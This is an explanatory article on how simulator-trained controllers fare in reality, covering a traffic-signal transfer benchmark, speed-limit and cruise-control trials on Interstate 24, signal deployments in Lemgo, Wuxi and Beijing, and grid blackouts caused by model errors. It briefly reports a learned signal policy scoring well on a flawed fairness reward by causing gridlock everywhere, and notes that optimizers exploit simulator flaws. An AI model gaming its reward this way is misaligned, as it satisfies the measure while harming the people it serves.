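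In a network of several junctions, the traffic reaching one signal depends on the neighbouring signals. A separate pair of models for each junction ignores this influence, but a single pair for the whole network has to learn from an enormous number of combinations of states and actions. JL-GAT, the multi-junction version, gives each junction its own models and adds the states and actions of nearby junctions to their inputs. On the five larger networks, JL-GAT had a smaller performance loss than UGAT in 31 of 40 cases.

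A safety guard handles forbidden signal changes more directly. It removes the illegal actions and carries out the policy's highest-ranked legal one. Without it, the signal ignores an illegal request and stays as it is. Under one set of rules at Tempe's single junction, travel time was 1,007 seconds with direct transfer and 161 seconds with a policy trained on random sets of rules and fitted with the guard. Across all cases, adding the guard to that kind of training lowered DQN's median loss from 38 to 28 seconds. Al Rafi and colleagues didn't test the guard on the uncorrected policy, so it's unclear how much the retraining contributes.

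### Commands that take effect late

Many signals show a countdown before they change, which the benchmark models as a fixed delay. The controller issues a command every 10 seconds, so with a 20-second delay, two earlier commands are still pending when it issues the next. A policy based on the current queue will give a road a green light even though the pending commands may already be about to clear its queue.

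One correction, Delayed-Q, learns a model f of how the traffic responds to each command and runs it through the commands that are still waiting. If the present state is s and the waiting commands are a₁ and a₂, the controller predicts:

ŝ = f(f(s, a₁), a₂)

It then picks the action with the highest Q(ŝ, a). Another method, PRLight, predicts the traffic after the countdown in a single step and takes neighbouring junctions into account. With DQN, the two methods had median losses of 60 and 61 seconds.

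Al Rafi and colleagues added two controls. One policy trained for the same extra time in a simulator without delays, and its median loss was 341 seconds. Further training alone therefore lowered the loss by 125 seconds. Another policy trained with the delay but acted on the present state, and its loss was 350 seconds, so experience of the delay did not help without a prediction. The other gaps have no such control, and some of the recovery there may also come from extra training.

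The corrected policies assumed a 20-second delay, whatever the real delay was. When the real delay was 20 seconds, Delayed-Q cut DQN's median loss from 404 to 22 seconds. When it was 60 seconds, Delayed-Q still cut the loss from 529 to 85. For PressLight, correction cut the median loss over all delays from 499 to 66 seconds. The clearest exception was Hangzhou's single junction, where Delayed-Q cut DQN's loss only from 243 to 213 seconds with a 20-second delay.

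### Sensors that mislead or fail

Reconstruction was the best method overall for sensor problems. A neural network learns to turn corrupted readings back into the true ones, and the policy acts on the network's output. Four other methods compress the readings into a code meant to stay the same whether the sensors are good or bad. They recovered less of the lost performance, because a policy that ignores a distortion may also ignore useful information.

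Dead sensors are harder to correct for. In the benchmark, a dead detector reads zero, exactly like a detector on an empty lane, and the policy has no other input to distinguish the two. Al Rafi and colleagues tried six corrections. Even the best of the six for each case, picked after the results were known, did worse than direct transfer in 17 of 40 cases with DQN and 13 of 40 with PressLight. A city would have to choose a method in advance, so it would probably do worse.

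The failures also occurred under less extreme conditions. With a fifth of the detectors likely to fail, the best correction for DQN performed worse than direct transfer on six of ten networks. That rate of detector failure is realistic. In a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors that Al Rafi and colleagues cite, a quarter sent no data, and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

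The loss depends on which detectors fail as well as how many. At four of the five single junctions, DQN with direct transfer had the same loss at failure rates of 5% and 20%, presumably because the random draw disabled the same detectors both times. At one of these, in Bullhead City, the loss was 51 seconds at both rates but 2,381 seconds at 50%. A different draw at 20% might have disabled the detector this policy depends on.

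### When the city wants something else

The benchmark measures a reward gap by comparing each policy with an oracle, a policy trained in SUMO for 200 hours on the city's true goal. Regret is the oracle's score minus the policy's. Travel time can't measure this gap because the goal has changed. The true goals gave different weights to delay, emissions, fairness between roads, and near-collisions, and the correction methods received only a total score for each hour of traffic.

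The most successful method, reward inference, trains several short test policies, each on one part of the reward, and runs them in SUMO. It uses regression to estimate the weights of the true goal from their total scores, then retrains the policy in the simulator. It improved on the original policy in 24 of 40 cases with DQN and kept the original in the other 16. It can never do worse than the original, which is always one of its candidates.

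Two methods that searched over possible weights did worse than the original policy in 24 and 18 of 40 cases. Keeping the original policy as a candidate would have avoided those failures, so the comparison is weaker evidence about estimating the weights than it seems. Large losses also remained. For fairness on Bullhead City's larger network, the original policy scored −23.6, reward inference −20.1 and the oracle −3.5.

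At first, the fairness goal measured only how evenly the signal served the different roads, so a policy that caused gridlock on all of them scored better than one that was really fair. The researchers fixed this by also penalizing waiting time.

### Road incidents

Sim2Signal leaves lane closures for later work, but other researchers have tested signal controllers on incidents, with conflicting results. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) tested controllers at a simulated junction with one of two incidents. In the first, no vehicles arrived from the east for two hours in the middle of each run. The second blocked 50 metres of the left-most lanes on the same approach during the second and third hours of a four-hour run. A learned controller trained on incident scenarios clearly outperformed the other methods.

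*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) found that training on incidents did not improve a controller's performance during incidents unless the controller had explicit information about them. The paper introduces T-REX, an open-source test framework in which simulated drivers respond to incidents by changing their route, speed and lane, so the disruption spreads to junctions far from the blockage.

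The two results are compatible. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's tests, the trouble came from the same direction at the same time in every run, so a controller could learn a response to that pattern. Across a network, the same queue can have different causes. A green light will clear twelve cars held by a red, but not twelve cars held by a crash that has blocked the road beyond the junction. If the controller's readings are identical in both situations, it has to respond identically, however many crashes it trained on. The policy that acted on the present queue had a similar problem. It had trained extensively with delayed commands but had no estimate of what the traffic would be when its command took effect.

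## What happened when simulator-trained controllers ran on real roads?

Sim2Signal measures how much performance controllers lose when they move from one simulator to another, and real roads add problems that neither simulator contains. Few simulator-trained controllers have run in public traffic. The best documented is a policy that sets speed limits on Interstate 24, a motorway southeast of Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES test of 100 cars with learned cruise control took place on the same road. Learned signal controllers have also run in the German town of Lemgo and the Chinese city of Wuxi, and Beijing has installed AI-controlled signals, but there is less evidence for these.

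### Speed limits on Interstate 24

On 8 March 2024 a learned policy took control of the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24. These limits change with the traffic and appear on electronic signs, which warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. The signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart. The policy updates every sign every 30 seconds, and it made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe how they trained and tested it.

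Eight controllers trained on seven simulated miles of the westbound road in TransModeler, a microscopic traffic simulator. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane drove towards a busy two-lane ramp, where a queue formed. In the second hour, the inflow fell by half and the queue cleared. Only 5% of the simulated drivers were set to obey the signs.

Each controller receives the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor) from its own sensor and from that of the next controller upstream, where traffic comes from. It also receives the speed limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. It then picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The reward penalizes high limits in congestion, and favours gradual reductions before a queue and high limits when traffic allows. All controllers share one policy, so the researchers could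 train eight copies and install 67.

The low compliance rate probably helped the policy transfer. A policy can exploit a simulator's drivers only if they respond to it, and so few did that this one could gain little by changing the traffic. Most of its reward had to come from showing speed limits that suited the traffic already there. The signs may still influence more than 5% of drivers, because a car that obeys also slows the cars behind it.

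After a test on 17 simulated miles with 34 controllers, the policy ran in shadow mode from January 2024, receiving live radar data without controlling the signs. The researchers used this kind of testing to refine the rules they had added around the policy. They transferred the policy itself directly from the simulator.

### Action masking and safety guards

Action masking removes forbidden actions before a policy selects one. On Interstate 24, it enforces a national rule that the speed limit may drop by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. The controllers set their limits in order, starting at the downstream end. If one sign will show 30, the sign before it can show only 30 or 40, so a driver approaching a jam may pass limits of 60, 50, 40 and 30. Limits may rise by any amount. In training, the reward only encouraged gradual reductions, and the researchers added the mask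 for testing and deployment.

Safety guards then check the policy's chosen limit. One guard keeps the limit close to the real traffic speed, because the traffic management centre wants limits it can easily explain to drivers. If the policy picks 30 while traffic moves at 47, the guard raises the limit to 50, or to 40 if the next sign shows 30. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded road where traffic moves at 34, the guard lowers the limit to 40.

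Some controllers slow traffic well before a jam so that the jam can dissolve. Zhang and colleagues mention one, SPECIALIST, which is based on a theory of traffic waves and resolved nearly 80% of the waves it acted on along 14 kilometres of the Dutch A12 motorway. The guard largely prevents this approach because it ties the speed limit to the current speed, so the Interstate 24 signs work more as a warning system.

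Another guard lowers any limit above the local maximum, which is 55 or 65 on some stretches. The last guard removes a high limit that appears on a single sign between two lower ones, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

### How often the policy was in control

According to the paper's abstract, the learned system operates up to 98% of the time, and the guards override it for the rest. That figure excludes six gantries in each direction where the local maximum is below 70. The table gives the percentage of decisions that the guards left unaltered and the percentage that each guard changed.

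| | Unaltered | Speed matching | Local maximum | Single high sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all gantries | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| Eastbound, all gantries | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Westbound, without low-limit gantries | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Eastbound, without low-limit gantries | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Westbound peak, without low-limit gantries | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Eastbound peak, without low-limit gantries | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

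The difference between 98% and 81% arose because the eight simulated sites all had the same maximum speed limit, so the policy never learned that some places have a lower one. On an empty road it chooses 70 everywhere, and the guard lowers the limit where the maximum is below 70. Westbound, overrides at six of the 34 gantries make up 16.1% of all decisions, so the guard must have changed the policy's choice at those six about nine times out of ten. These overrides are frequent but harmless, because the correct limit is a fixed number already set in the guard.

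The policy has more trouble at peak hours. Most decisions in a 24-hour average are made in free-flowing traffic, where a limit of 70 is the obvious choice. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions, even without the low-limit gantries. Most of those changes were speed corrections, made because the policy's limit was too far from the speed of the traffic. The percentages count the policy's output after masking, so they don't include cases where the mask removed the limit the policy would have preferred.

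A decision can be poor even if no guard changes it, so the researchers compared the decisions with what drivers encountered further along the road.

### Warnings and response times

Zhang and colleagues tested the signs on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using cameras that track every vehicle on about four miles of Interstate 24. From the measured speeds, they reconstructed the trips of virtual vehicles. If a vehicle dropped below 30 miles per hour between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 as the vehicle passed. The learned policy gave this warning in 88.6% of such cases. The older rule-based controller, which displays a limit close to the current traffic speed, would have given it in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

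The older controller ran in the background on the same data, so the comparison of the two controllers' warnings is fairly strong. It doesn't show that drivers slowed down in response.

The measured success rate also depended on which sensors the researchers used for the evaluation. The policy receives radar speeds averaged over 90 seconds and all lanes. When the researchers also used radar data for the evaluation, the success rate was 98.0%, almost ten points higher than with the cameras. The averaging hides short slowdowns in both the controller's input and the evaluation. A city that checks a controller only with the controller's own sensors can therefore miss the same problems the controller misses.

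In a replay that gave the policy camera data, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. About half of the missed warnings were therefore due to the coarse radar data, an observation gap that can be reduced without retraining.

The researchers also labelled 546 unusual jams, such as those caused by crashes, between January and June 2024. On average, the learned policy responded less than a minute after a jam started, while the rule-based controller took 2.15 minutes. When the traffic management centre had a record of the event, it appeared more than nine minutes after the start. Some of the centre's staff now treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as a sign of an incident and check the nearby cameras.

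None of these results measures the sim-to-real gap directly, because the researchers used different measures in the simulator and on the road. In the simulator they compared controllers by how well traffic moved and how much speeds varied, but on the road they measured warnings, response times and crashes.

### Why the crash figures do not isolate the learned policy

The abstract also reports that the speed-limit system cut the crash rate by 26%. The comparison covers the year before and the year after 20 June 2023, when the signs began operating under the rule-based controller. The learned policy took over in March 2024, so it ran for only about 15 weeks of the second year. Zhang and colleagues pooled the data from both controllers to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects.

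The researchers divided the crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit when each crash happened. For the earlier year, they ran the algorithm on old radar data to estimate when the sign would have shown one.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

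The 26% figure adds the 14% fall to the 12% rise, which assumes that crashes under normal limits indicate what would have happened without the signs. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so the signs may have slightly reduced crashes per vehicle.

But the split could be misleading, because the researchers used real sign records to classify crashes in one year and a reconstruction in the other. If this difference in method moved about three crashes a month from one group to the other, the table would look much the same even if the signs had no effect. Chance could also explain the fall in crashes under reduced limits from about 221 to 190 a year, which is only one and a half standard deviations if crashes occur independently.

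Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. This drop is harder to attribute to chance, and the count doesn't depend on the split. Earlier warnings are a plausible cause, but the project also includes signs that close lanes and signal timings for diverted traffic, and most of the second year came before the learned policy. The researchers call the crash results preliminary.

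### One hundred cars in the morning traffic

CIRCLES used a learned policy to control the speed of a few cars, rather than using speed-limit signs to influence every driver weakly. It relied on the drivers behind those cars to follow them more smoothly. In November 2022, the project put 100 Nissan Rogues into westbound morning traffic on Interstate 24. The cars used the fifth version of the project's controller, which adjusts the settings of the car's own cruise control.

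Jang and colleagues predicted the benefit by replaying recorded speeds from the road in their simulator. When the controller drove 4% of the cars in congested traffic, fuel economy across all cars in the simulation rose by 9.1%, measured in miles per gallon. With other recordings, fuel use per mile fell by about 3% at a bottleneck and by 17 to 23% behind a strong traffic wave, and it didn't change in free-flowing traffic. A single predicted percentage is therefore of little use unless the real traffic resembles the recording.

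Before the road test, the simulations also showed that the policy trained for low speeds saved a lot of fuel in free-flowing traffic, but did so by slowing the traffic by more than a quarter. The team therefore used a second policy for speeds above 60 miles per hour.

The test week brought faults of another kind.

| Day | Cars with the learned policy | Recorded faults |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, while more than 80 used ordinary cruise control | Cruise control reacted late; target speeds were missing or stuck at default values; cars misjudged their direction; the speed setting went to 59 miles per hour at a standstill |
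| Tuesday | 8; bad weather kept the main fleet off the road | None |
| Wednesday | More than 80 | Some cars took eastbound stretches for westbound; the server for target speeds was offline for about ten minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80 | The server answered slowly or not at all |
| Friday | 100 | None |

The direction error shows how such faults arise. The team wanted the policy active only westbound, where the morning jams form, so the program checked whether the car's latitude had risen since the last reading. In stopped traffic, small GPS errors could make the latitude appear to fall. The program then classified the car as not westbound, which could switch the policy off in the jams it was meant to smooth. The final version compared the car's position with a map and determined the direction by a vote over the last ten comparisons.

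Thursday's fault came from a database query whose workload grew exponentially, and the team fixed it by storing the results for reuse. More realistic simulated drivers would not have prevented either problem. Besides its traffic model, a policy on a real road depends on servers, position signals and cables, and much of the week's work went into those.

An earlier test with four cars had suggested a small sim-to-real gap. In it, the team used the simulator to replay the recorded movements of the controlled cars and the cars in front of them. This checks whether the controlled car behaves as predicted, but not whether the human drivers behind it do, and those drivers account for most of the predicted fuel saving.

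### Field evidence without a counterfactual

Nobody knows how much fuel the traffic would have used on those mornings without the controlled cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day to use another morning as a baseline. Jang and colleagues therefore grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car and compared the groups. They used the camera data from seven to nine on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday mornings, including the morning when the server failed.

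Speed variation and estimated fuel use were lowest close behind a controlled car and increased with distance. In Friday's slower traffic, a statistical measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres. This is the pattern one would expect if the controlled cars smoothed the waves.

Two other factors could explain part of this result. Average speed also increased with distance behind the controlled cars, and fuel use was measured per unit of time. Suppose one car drives at 10 metres per second and burns 1.0 gram of fuel per second, while another drives at 12 metres per second and burns 1.1 grams per second. The slower car uses less fuel per second but more per kilometre, 100 grams compared with 92. A lower rate behind the controlled cars is therefore weak evidence that drivers used less fuel per trip.

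The distance to a controlled car also depends on congestion. If one car in 50 is controlled, the controlled cars are about a kilometre apart when traffic is spaced at 20 metres, and three kilometres apart when it is spaced at 60 metres. Slow, dense traffic will be over-represented at short distances even if the controlled cars have no effect. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower speeds to the gaps that the controlled cars open, which may be right, but a comparison by distance alone can't separate the effect of those gaps from that of congestion.

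They also compared Friday with Tuesday, when few controlled cars were on the road. Speeds were more evenly spread on Friday, but the researchers acknowledge that bad weather on Tuesday makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, studied another car from the same test week, a Toyota whose controller mathematicians had designed by hand. They compared the traffic behind the car with the traffic in front, which it could not have influenced. Over 1.4 kilometres, the variance in speed was 50% lower behind the car. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and the oscillations returned after about 600 metres. This comparison is more direct but covers only one car on one morning.

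The result supports the idea that one car can smooth a wave, but it doesn't show that a policy needs simulator training to do so. The Toyota also lost the signal from its front sensor several times, which could have led the controller to assume a much larger gap than there was and accelerate.

A later study, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much removing the waves could reduce emissions. It reconstructed individual trips from speeds measured over nine weeks of weekday peak traffic on the same stretch of Interstate 24. For each trip, it calculated a smoother one with the same start, end and travel time, in which the car never got ahead of the original or fell more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind it. The smoother trips cut carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by 9.8 to 14.1%, depending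 on the lane, and the potential reduction for trucks was roughly twice as large.

The limit on the gap matters because earlier field experiments found that other drivers cut into large gaps or tailgate the car that leaves them. Some methods need a gap of up to 0.2 miles. Ji and colleagues warn that most earlier studies assumed such gaps could last, and so may have overestimated the savings.

The reported reductions for the learned controllers of Jang's group are 35% in simulation and 12 to 16% in the field. Traffic differed between the two, so the difference in reductions only roughly measures the sim-to-real gap. The field figure may also be too high, because it is about as large as the reduction Ji and colleagues calculate would be possible if every car's trip were smoothed, and CIRCLES controlled only a few percent of cars. This comparison is also rough, because the two estimates use different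 emission models and different days.

### Signals in Lemgo

Lemgo's learned controller ran at one junction with four streets and four pedestrian crossings. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) introduced the controller's training environment, LemgoRL, which combines a model of the junction with a unit that enforces traffic law. According to Müller and Sabatelli's *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the model runs in SUMO and its traffic demand comes from measurements of a typical afternoon rush hour.

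The policy chooses among eight permitted combinations of green lights, none of which lets fully conflicting streams go at once. The rule unit, which traffic engineers built with professional software, then makes sure that everyone has time to clear the junction before a conflicting stream gets a green light. The team also used action masking to block some light changes that were legal and reduced travel time but would have seemed unpleasant to drivers. They found this unpleasantness hard to express in a reward.

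At the real junction, the controller cut vehicles' travel time by about 10% on average, according to *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), a statement by Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, which ran the project. The statement also reports 15 to 20% less noise and pollution and up to 20% fewer stops, but those figures come from the simulator.

The project's leader explained in a later talk that the 10% came from nine comparisons between the learned and the conventional controller (Müller 2024, in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*). Each comparison covered periods of one to several hours with very similar amounts of traffic. Cameras at the junction measured the travel times. They couldn't detect cars queuing beyond their view, so the team also checked Google's travel data for 300 metres in each direction and found a reduction there too.

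That check rules out one obvious source of a false gain, which is the controller moving the queue to where no camera can detect it. Nine hand-picked comparisons are still a small sample. Periods with the same amount of traffic can differ in weather or in the mix of turning cars, and the slides give no range for the nine results. A gain of about 10% is plausible, but the gain over a full year could be noticeably smaller or larger.

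Fraunhofer called this the world's first use of reinforcement learning to control signals at a real junction. But a year later, *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2023), a paper by members of the same team, stated that nobody had deployed such methods in the real world. That statement probably summarized the earlier literature and left out the team's own trial.

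### Signals in Wuxi and Beijing

*Brief Industry Paper* (Ye, Ling and colleagues, 2023) presents RTLight, a system in which a digital twin supplies the learner with traffic information that roadside equipment can't easily provide in real time. Controllers at different junctions also share what they learn. The team deployed RTLight in Wuxi's Xishan district for large-scale validation.

The paper's abstract reports significantly better control in various real-world traffic scenarios, but gives no number and doesn't name what the system was compared with. In signal-control research, "real-world traffic scenarios" often means simulations built from real maps and traffic counts. The deployment is evidence that the system can operate signals in a city, but the abstract alone doesn't show that traffic on the street improved.

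Beijing has published figures but little about where they came from. *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), in the newspaper Beijing Daily, describes AI-controlled signals at 19 junctions in the Haidian district. Cameras and other sensors track vehicles and build a digital twin of the traffic. An AI model analyses flows and queues and generates about 200 signal plans within 50 seconds. The system can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. After the system went live, speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the junctions.

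The report doesn't say whether a simulator scores the 200 plans or trained the model that creates them. It also doesn't give the baseline period, the length of the measurement or any comparison with similar junctions, so the gains could include the effects of a school holiday or the end of roadworks. The two percentages may not be independent evidence, because a 21% rise in speed would by itself lower an index based on travel time by about 17%.

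The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. According to the newspaper, traditional signals keep the same timing all day. If that was true of these 13 junctions, a much simpler controller that extends the green when a queue forms might have achieved a good part of the improvement. Lemgo's figure is smaller, but it was measured against the controller the junction already used.

### Trials that nobody publishes

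The published cases probably make learned controllers look better than they are. Suppose these controllers were no better than the ones they replaced, and each trial measured the change in travel time with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If teams published only gains above 5%, they would publish about three trials in ten, with an average gain of 11%. The same selection effect inflates an optimizer's best score. Lemgo's 10% may still be real, but a few published successes can't show how often such projects succeed.

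The teams that built the systems on Interstate 24 and in Lemgo also evaluated them, though their accounts include setbacks. In Lemgo, the team planned to control ten signals along a street but managed only one junction because fitting the equipment took so much work. The wireless link between the sensors and the control cabinet also dropped out, so the team switched to a more stable frequency. By 2024 Müller was presenting a follow-up project for connected junctions.

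Some systems are withdrawn for reasons unrelated to their models. Clark (2026), in *Why Indiana Is Banning Variable Speed Limit Signs*, reports that Indiana is giving up the signs two years after installing them. The signs worked, but they created legal problems. A controller on Interstate 24 could pass every technical test and still face the same problems, since drivers have to obey a limit that may change every 30 seconds.

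## What happens when a power grid departs from its model?

Grid operators have relied on simulators for decades and have good records of what happens when one is wrong. They have less time to react than traffic engineers, who can replace a poor signal plan the day after it causes a queue. If a grid's real limits are lower than the simulated ones, everything may look normal until a line fails, and the grid can then collapse in just over a minute.

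### Limits that come from a model

Operators try to run a grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or power station, a standard called N-1 security. They can't safely test this on the real grid, so they simulate each loss. Steady-state equations are used to find overloads and voltage problems, and a dynamic simulation is used to check whether the generators stay in step over the next few seconds. Engineers repeat both calculations with more and more power on an important route until the simulated grid fails. They set the operating limit at that power level minus a safety margin.

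Within those limits, an optimizer looks for the cheapest way to meet demand. Cheap power often comes from far away, so the cheapest schedule tends to load the lines up to the limit, and that limit is itself calculated with a model. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) describes the use of such models at every stage, from long-term planning to minute-by-minute operation.

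Britain's system operator, NESO, proposed lowering the grid's minimum inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines that slows a fall in frequency. The case for the lower limit depends on simulations, probability estimates and cost appraisals. An independent review, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, found the general approach to risk sound but criticized the simplified frequency model and the lack of detailed validation.

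### A limit set too high

Suppose a long line brings hydropower to a city that needs 1,200 megawatts. Hydropower costs €20 per megawatt-hour, and power from the city's own gas plants costs €70. After the worst single failure, the most that the line can carry is:

P_max = V₁V₂B

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, as fractions of their normal values. B depends on the remaining equipment and is 1,000 megawatts here. In the model, the gas plants hold the city's voltage at its normal value, so P_max is 1,000 megawatts. The engineers subtract a 10% margin and set the limit at 900. The optimizer imports 900 megawatts and generates 300 in the city, which costs €39,000 an hour.

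The real gas plants can't supply enough reactive power to hold the city's voltage at normal after the failure. It would settle at 0.88 of normal, so the line could carry only 880 megawatts. If the failure happens while 900 megawatts are flowing, the grid has no stable state to settle into. A correct model with the same margin would have given a limit of 792 megawatts and a cost of €44,400 an hour, so the error looks like a saving of €5,400 an hour.

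Until something fails, the line carries 900 megawatts without trouble and months of measurements match the model, so nothing in normal operation reveals the error. A cautious dispatcher who imported only 750 megawatts would never have run into it. The optimizer imports 900 whenever demand allows, because each extra megawatt saves €50 an hour.

The errors that remain uncorrected in a grid model are more likely to be the dangerous ones. Someone will probably look into a limit that is too low because it wastes money every hour, whereas a limit that is too high saves money until a failure occurs.

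### The blackout of 10 August 1996

In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt reconstructed a failure of this kind in western North America. They did the work at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest.

That Saturday afternoon, a lot of power was flowing south to California over alternating-current lines and a direct-current line. Two major lines in the Northwest were already out of service. At 15:42 a third, which carried 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines, some of which then carried up to 115% of their rated load. About five minutes later, one line tripped because of a faulty relay and another sagged into a tree. At 15:47:37 the thirteen generators running at the McNary dam began to switch off one after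 another because their protection equipment malfunctioned.

Power then began to swing back and forth across the grid every four or five seconds. After 75 seconds the alternating-current lines to California disconnected, and the grid broke into four islands. In all, 7.49 million customers lost power.

Kosterev and colleagues simulated the same sequence of events with the standard model, which utilities used for planning and operation. In the simulation, the swings died out, the voltage didn't keep falling, and the direct-current line carried constant power. The dip in frequency after the McNary failures was only 60% as deep as the real one.

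The engineers then revised the model until it reproduced the event, comparing the swings by frequency and damping ratio. Swings shrink when the damping ratio is positive and grow when it is negative.

| Stage | Recorded | Revised model | Growth per swing, recorded and revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% | none, none |
| After power stations raise their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% | 18%, 18% |
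| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% | 62%, 49% |

### What the model lacked

The revision took five changes.

| Part of the grid | Standard model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with detailed controls |
| Automatic generation control, which restores frequency and agreed flows | Left out | Added at three hydropower plants |
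| Large steam turbines | Raise output when frequency falls | Give no immediate response |
| Plants on the lower Columbia River | Slower voltage controls left out | Controls and limiters reduce the plants' voltage support |
| Customers' demand | Draws a constant current in the Northwest and Canada | Mix of motors and other loads |

Most of these errors are misspecification, because no choice of parameters could have added a missing controller to the standard model. Each change to the model also accounted for a particular mismatch. For example, the simulated frequency closely followed the real one once the simulated steam turbines no longer responded immediately.

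The change to demand is less certain. After the other four changes, the simulated swings still had too much damping, so the engineers altered the loads to improve the match. They had a good physical reason, since air conditioners and irrigation pumps run on motors and are used heavily in August. But a change that closes the remaining gap may also absorb errors from elsewhere, which the calibration formula represents as δ.

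Utilities began using the changes on an interim basis in studies of how much power their lines could safely transfer. At that point the revised model had matched only the event engineers used to build it, so it was calibrated but not yet validated.

Later tests found many more errors. Bonneville compared plant owners' models with recordings of real disturbances, and Silverstein and colleagues report that 60 to 70% of the models didn't accurately predict the plant's response. When Arizona lost 1,700 megawatts of generation in July 2012, the western model again failed to predict the frequency closely until engineers recalibrated it. A good model can also expose a fault in the equipment. In 2009 the generators at the Grand Coulee dam responded to a swing differently from their model because a stabilizer had stopped working.

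AI played no part in the 1996 blackout, which began with trees, a relay and faulty generator protection. A better model would not have prevented those faults, but it could have shown that the grid might not survive them with so much power flowing south. Any optimizer that used the standard model, whether an ordinary dispatch program or a learned policy, would have relied on the same faulty predictions. A policy trained on that model would have been rewarded for cheap imports and never exposed to a growing power swing.

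Much simpler automatic controls also contributed. When the McNary generators failed, automatic generation control raised output elsewhere to restore the frequency and the flow to California. Most of the extra power came from the upper Columbia, and it loaded the strained lines further and lowered the voltage. The controller corrected the two quantities it measured, but neither reflected the strain on those lines.

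*Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026) describes two earlier cases. In the 1970s engineers fitted the direct-current line with a control to damp north–south swings, but they eventually shut it off because it destabilized other swings, which they couldn't measure across the whole grid. Around the 1980s utilities installed faster voltage regulators, which helped generators stay in step after a fault but reduced the damping of swings. Engineers then added stabilizers to restore the damping, but these can stop working when a regulator reaches its limit, often when the grid needs them most. An optimizer that maximizes one kind of stability could easily reduce another.

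### Inverters and data centres

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. Control software determines how an inverter responds to a disturbance, whereas a spinning generator's first response depends on its mass and magnetic fields. The software differs between manufacturers and can act within thousandths of a second.

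RMS models, the usual simulations of a whole grid, average the electrical waves and leave out much of this fast behaviour. According to NESO's project report *Enhanced RMS (e-RMS) models for stability assurance*, they often fail to predict instability caused by inverters. A full simulation of the waves in one area can miss it too, and one of the whole country, with the manufacturers' own inverter models, could be too slow to use. The project therefore aimed to build averaged models with enough detail to capture the instability. In a report on fast oscillations, NESO adds that its studies depend on access to detailed models of existing and older equipment.

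The detailed model's slowness matters more to an optimizer than to an engineer, who can wait for one run of a single plan. A search that needs thousands of runs will probably compare plans using the averaged model, which tends to miss the instability.

Models of wind and solar plants were also hard to check. In 2014 Silverstein and colleagues noted that few of these plants had the fast recorders needed to compare a model with a real disturbance, and that plant designs varied widely.

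On the demand side, large data centres can cause a similar mismatch. In a simple load model, customers stay connected and their consumption changes smoothly with the voltage. A data centre may instead switch to its own backup supply when the voltage dips, which removes its load from the grid almost at once. If a fault on the earlier 50-hertz grid with H = 5 makes data centres drawing a twentieth of its capacity switch over together, the frequency starts to rise by 0.25 hertz per second. The voltage may rise as well, because lines that carry less power absorb less reactive power.

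An N-1 study would miss this if its load model kept the data centres connected, because it would simulate the failed line but not the demand that disappears as a result. Trudnowski expects large centralized loads to need special monitoring and automatic emergency schemes.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The official investigation, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found no single cause. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as Europe's first blackout from overvoltage and lists no AI system among the causes.

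Long lines that carry little power produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of swings. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the 472-page report.

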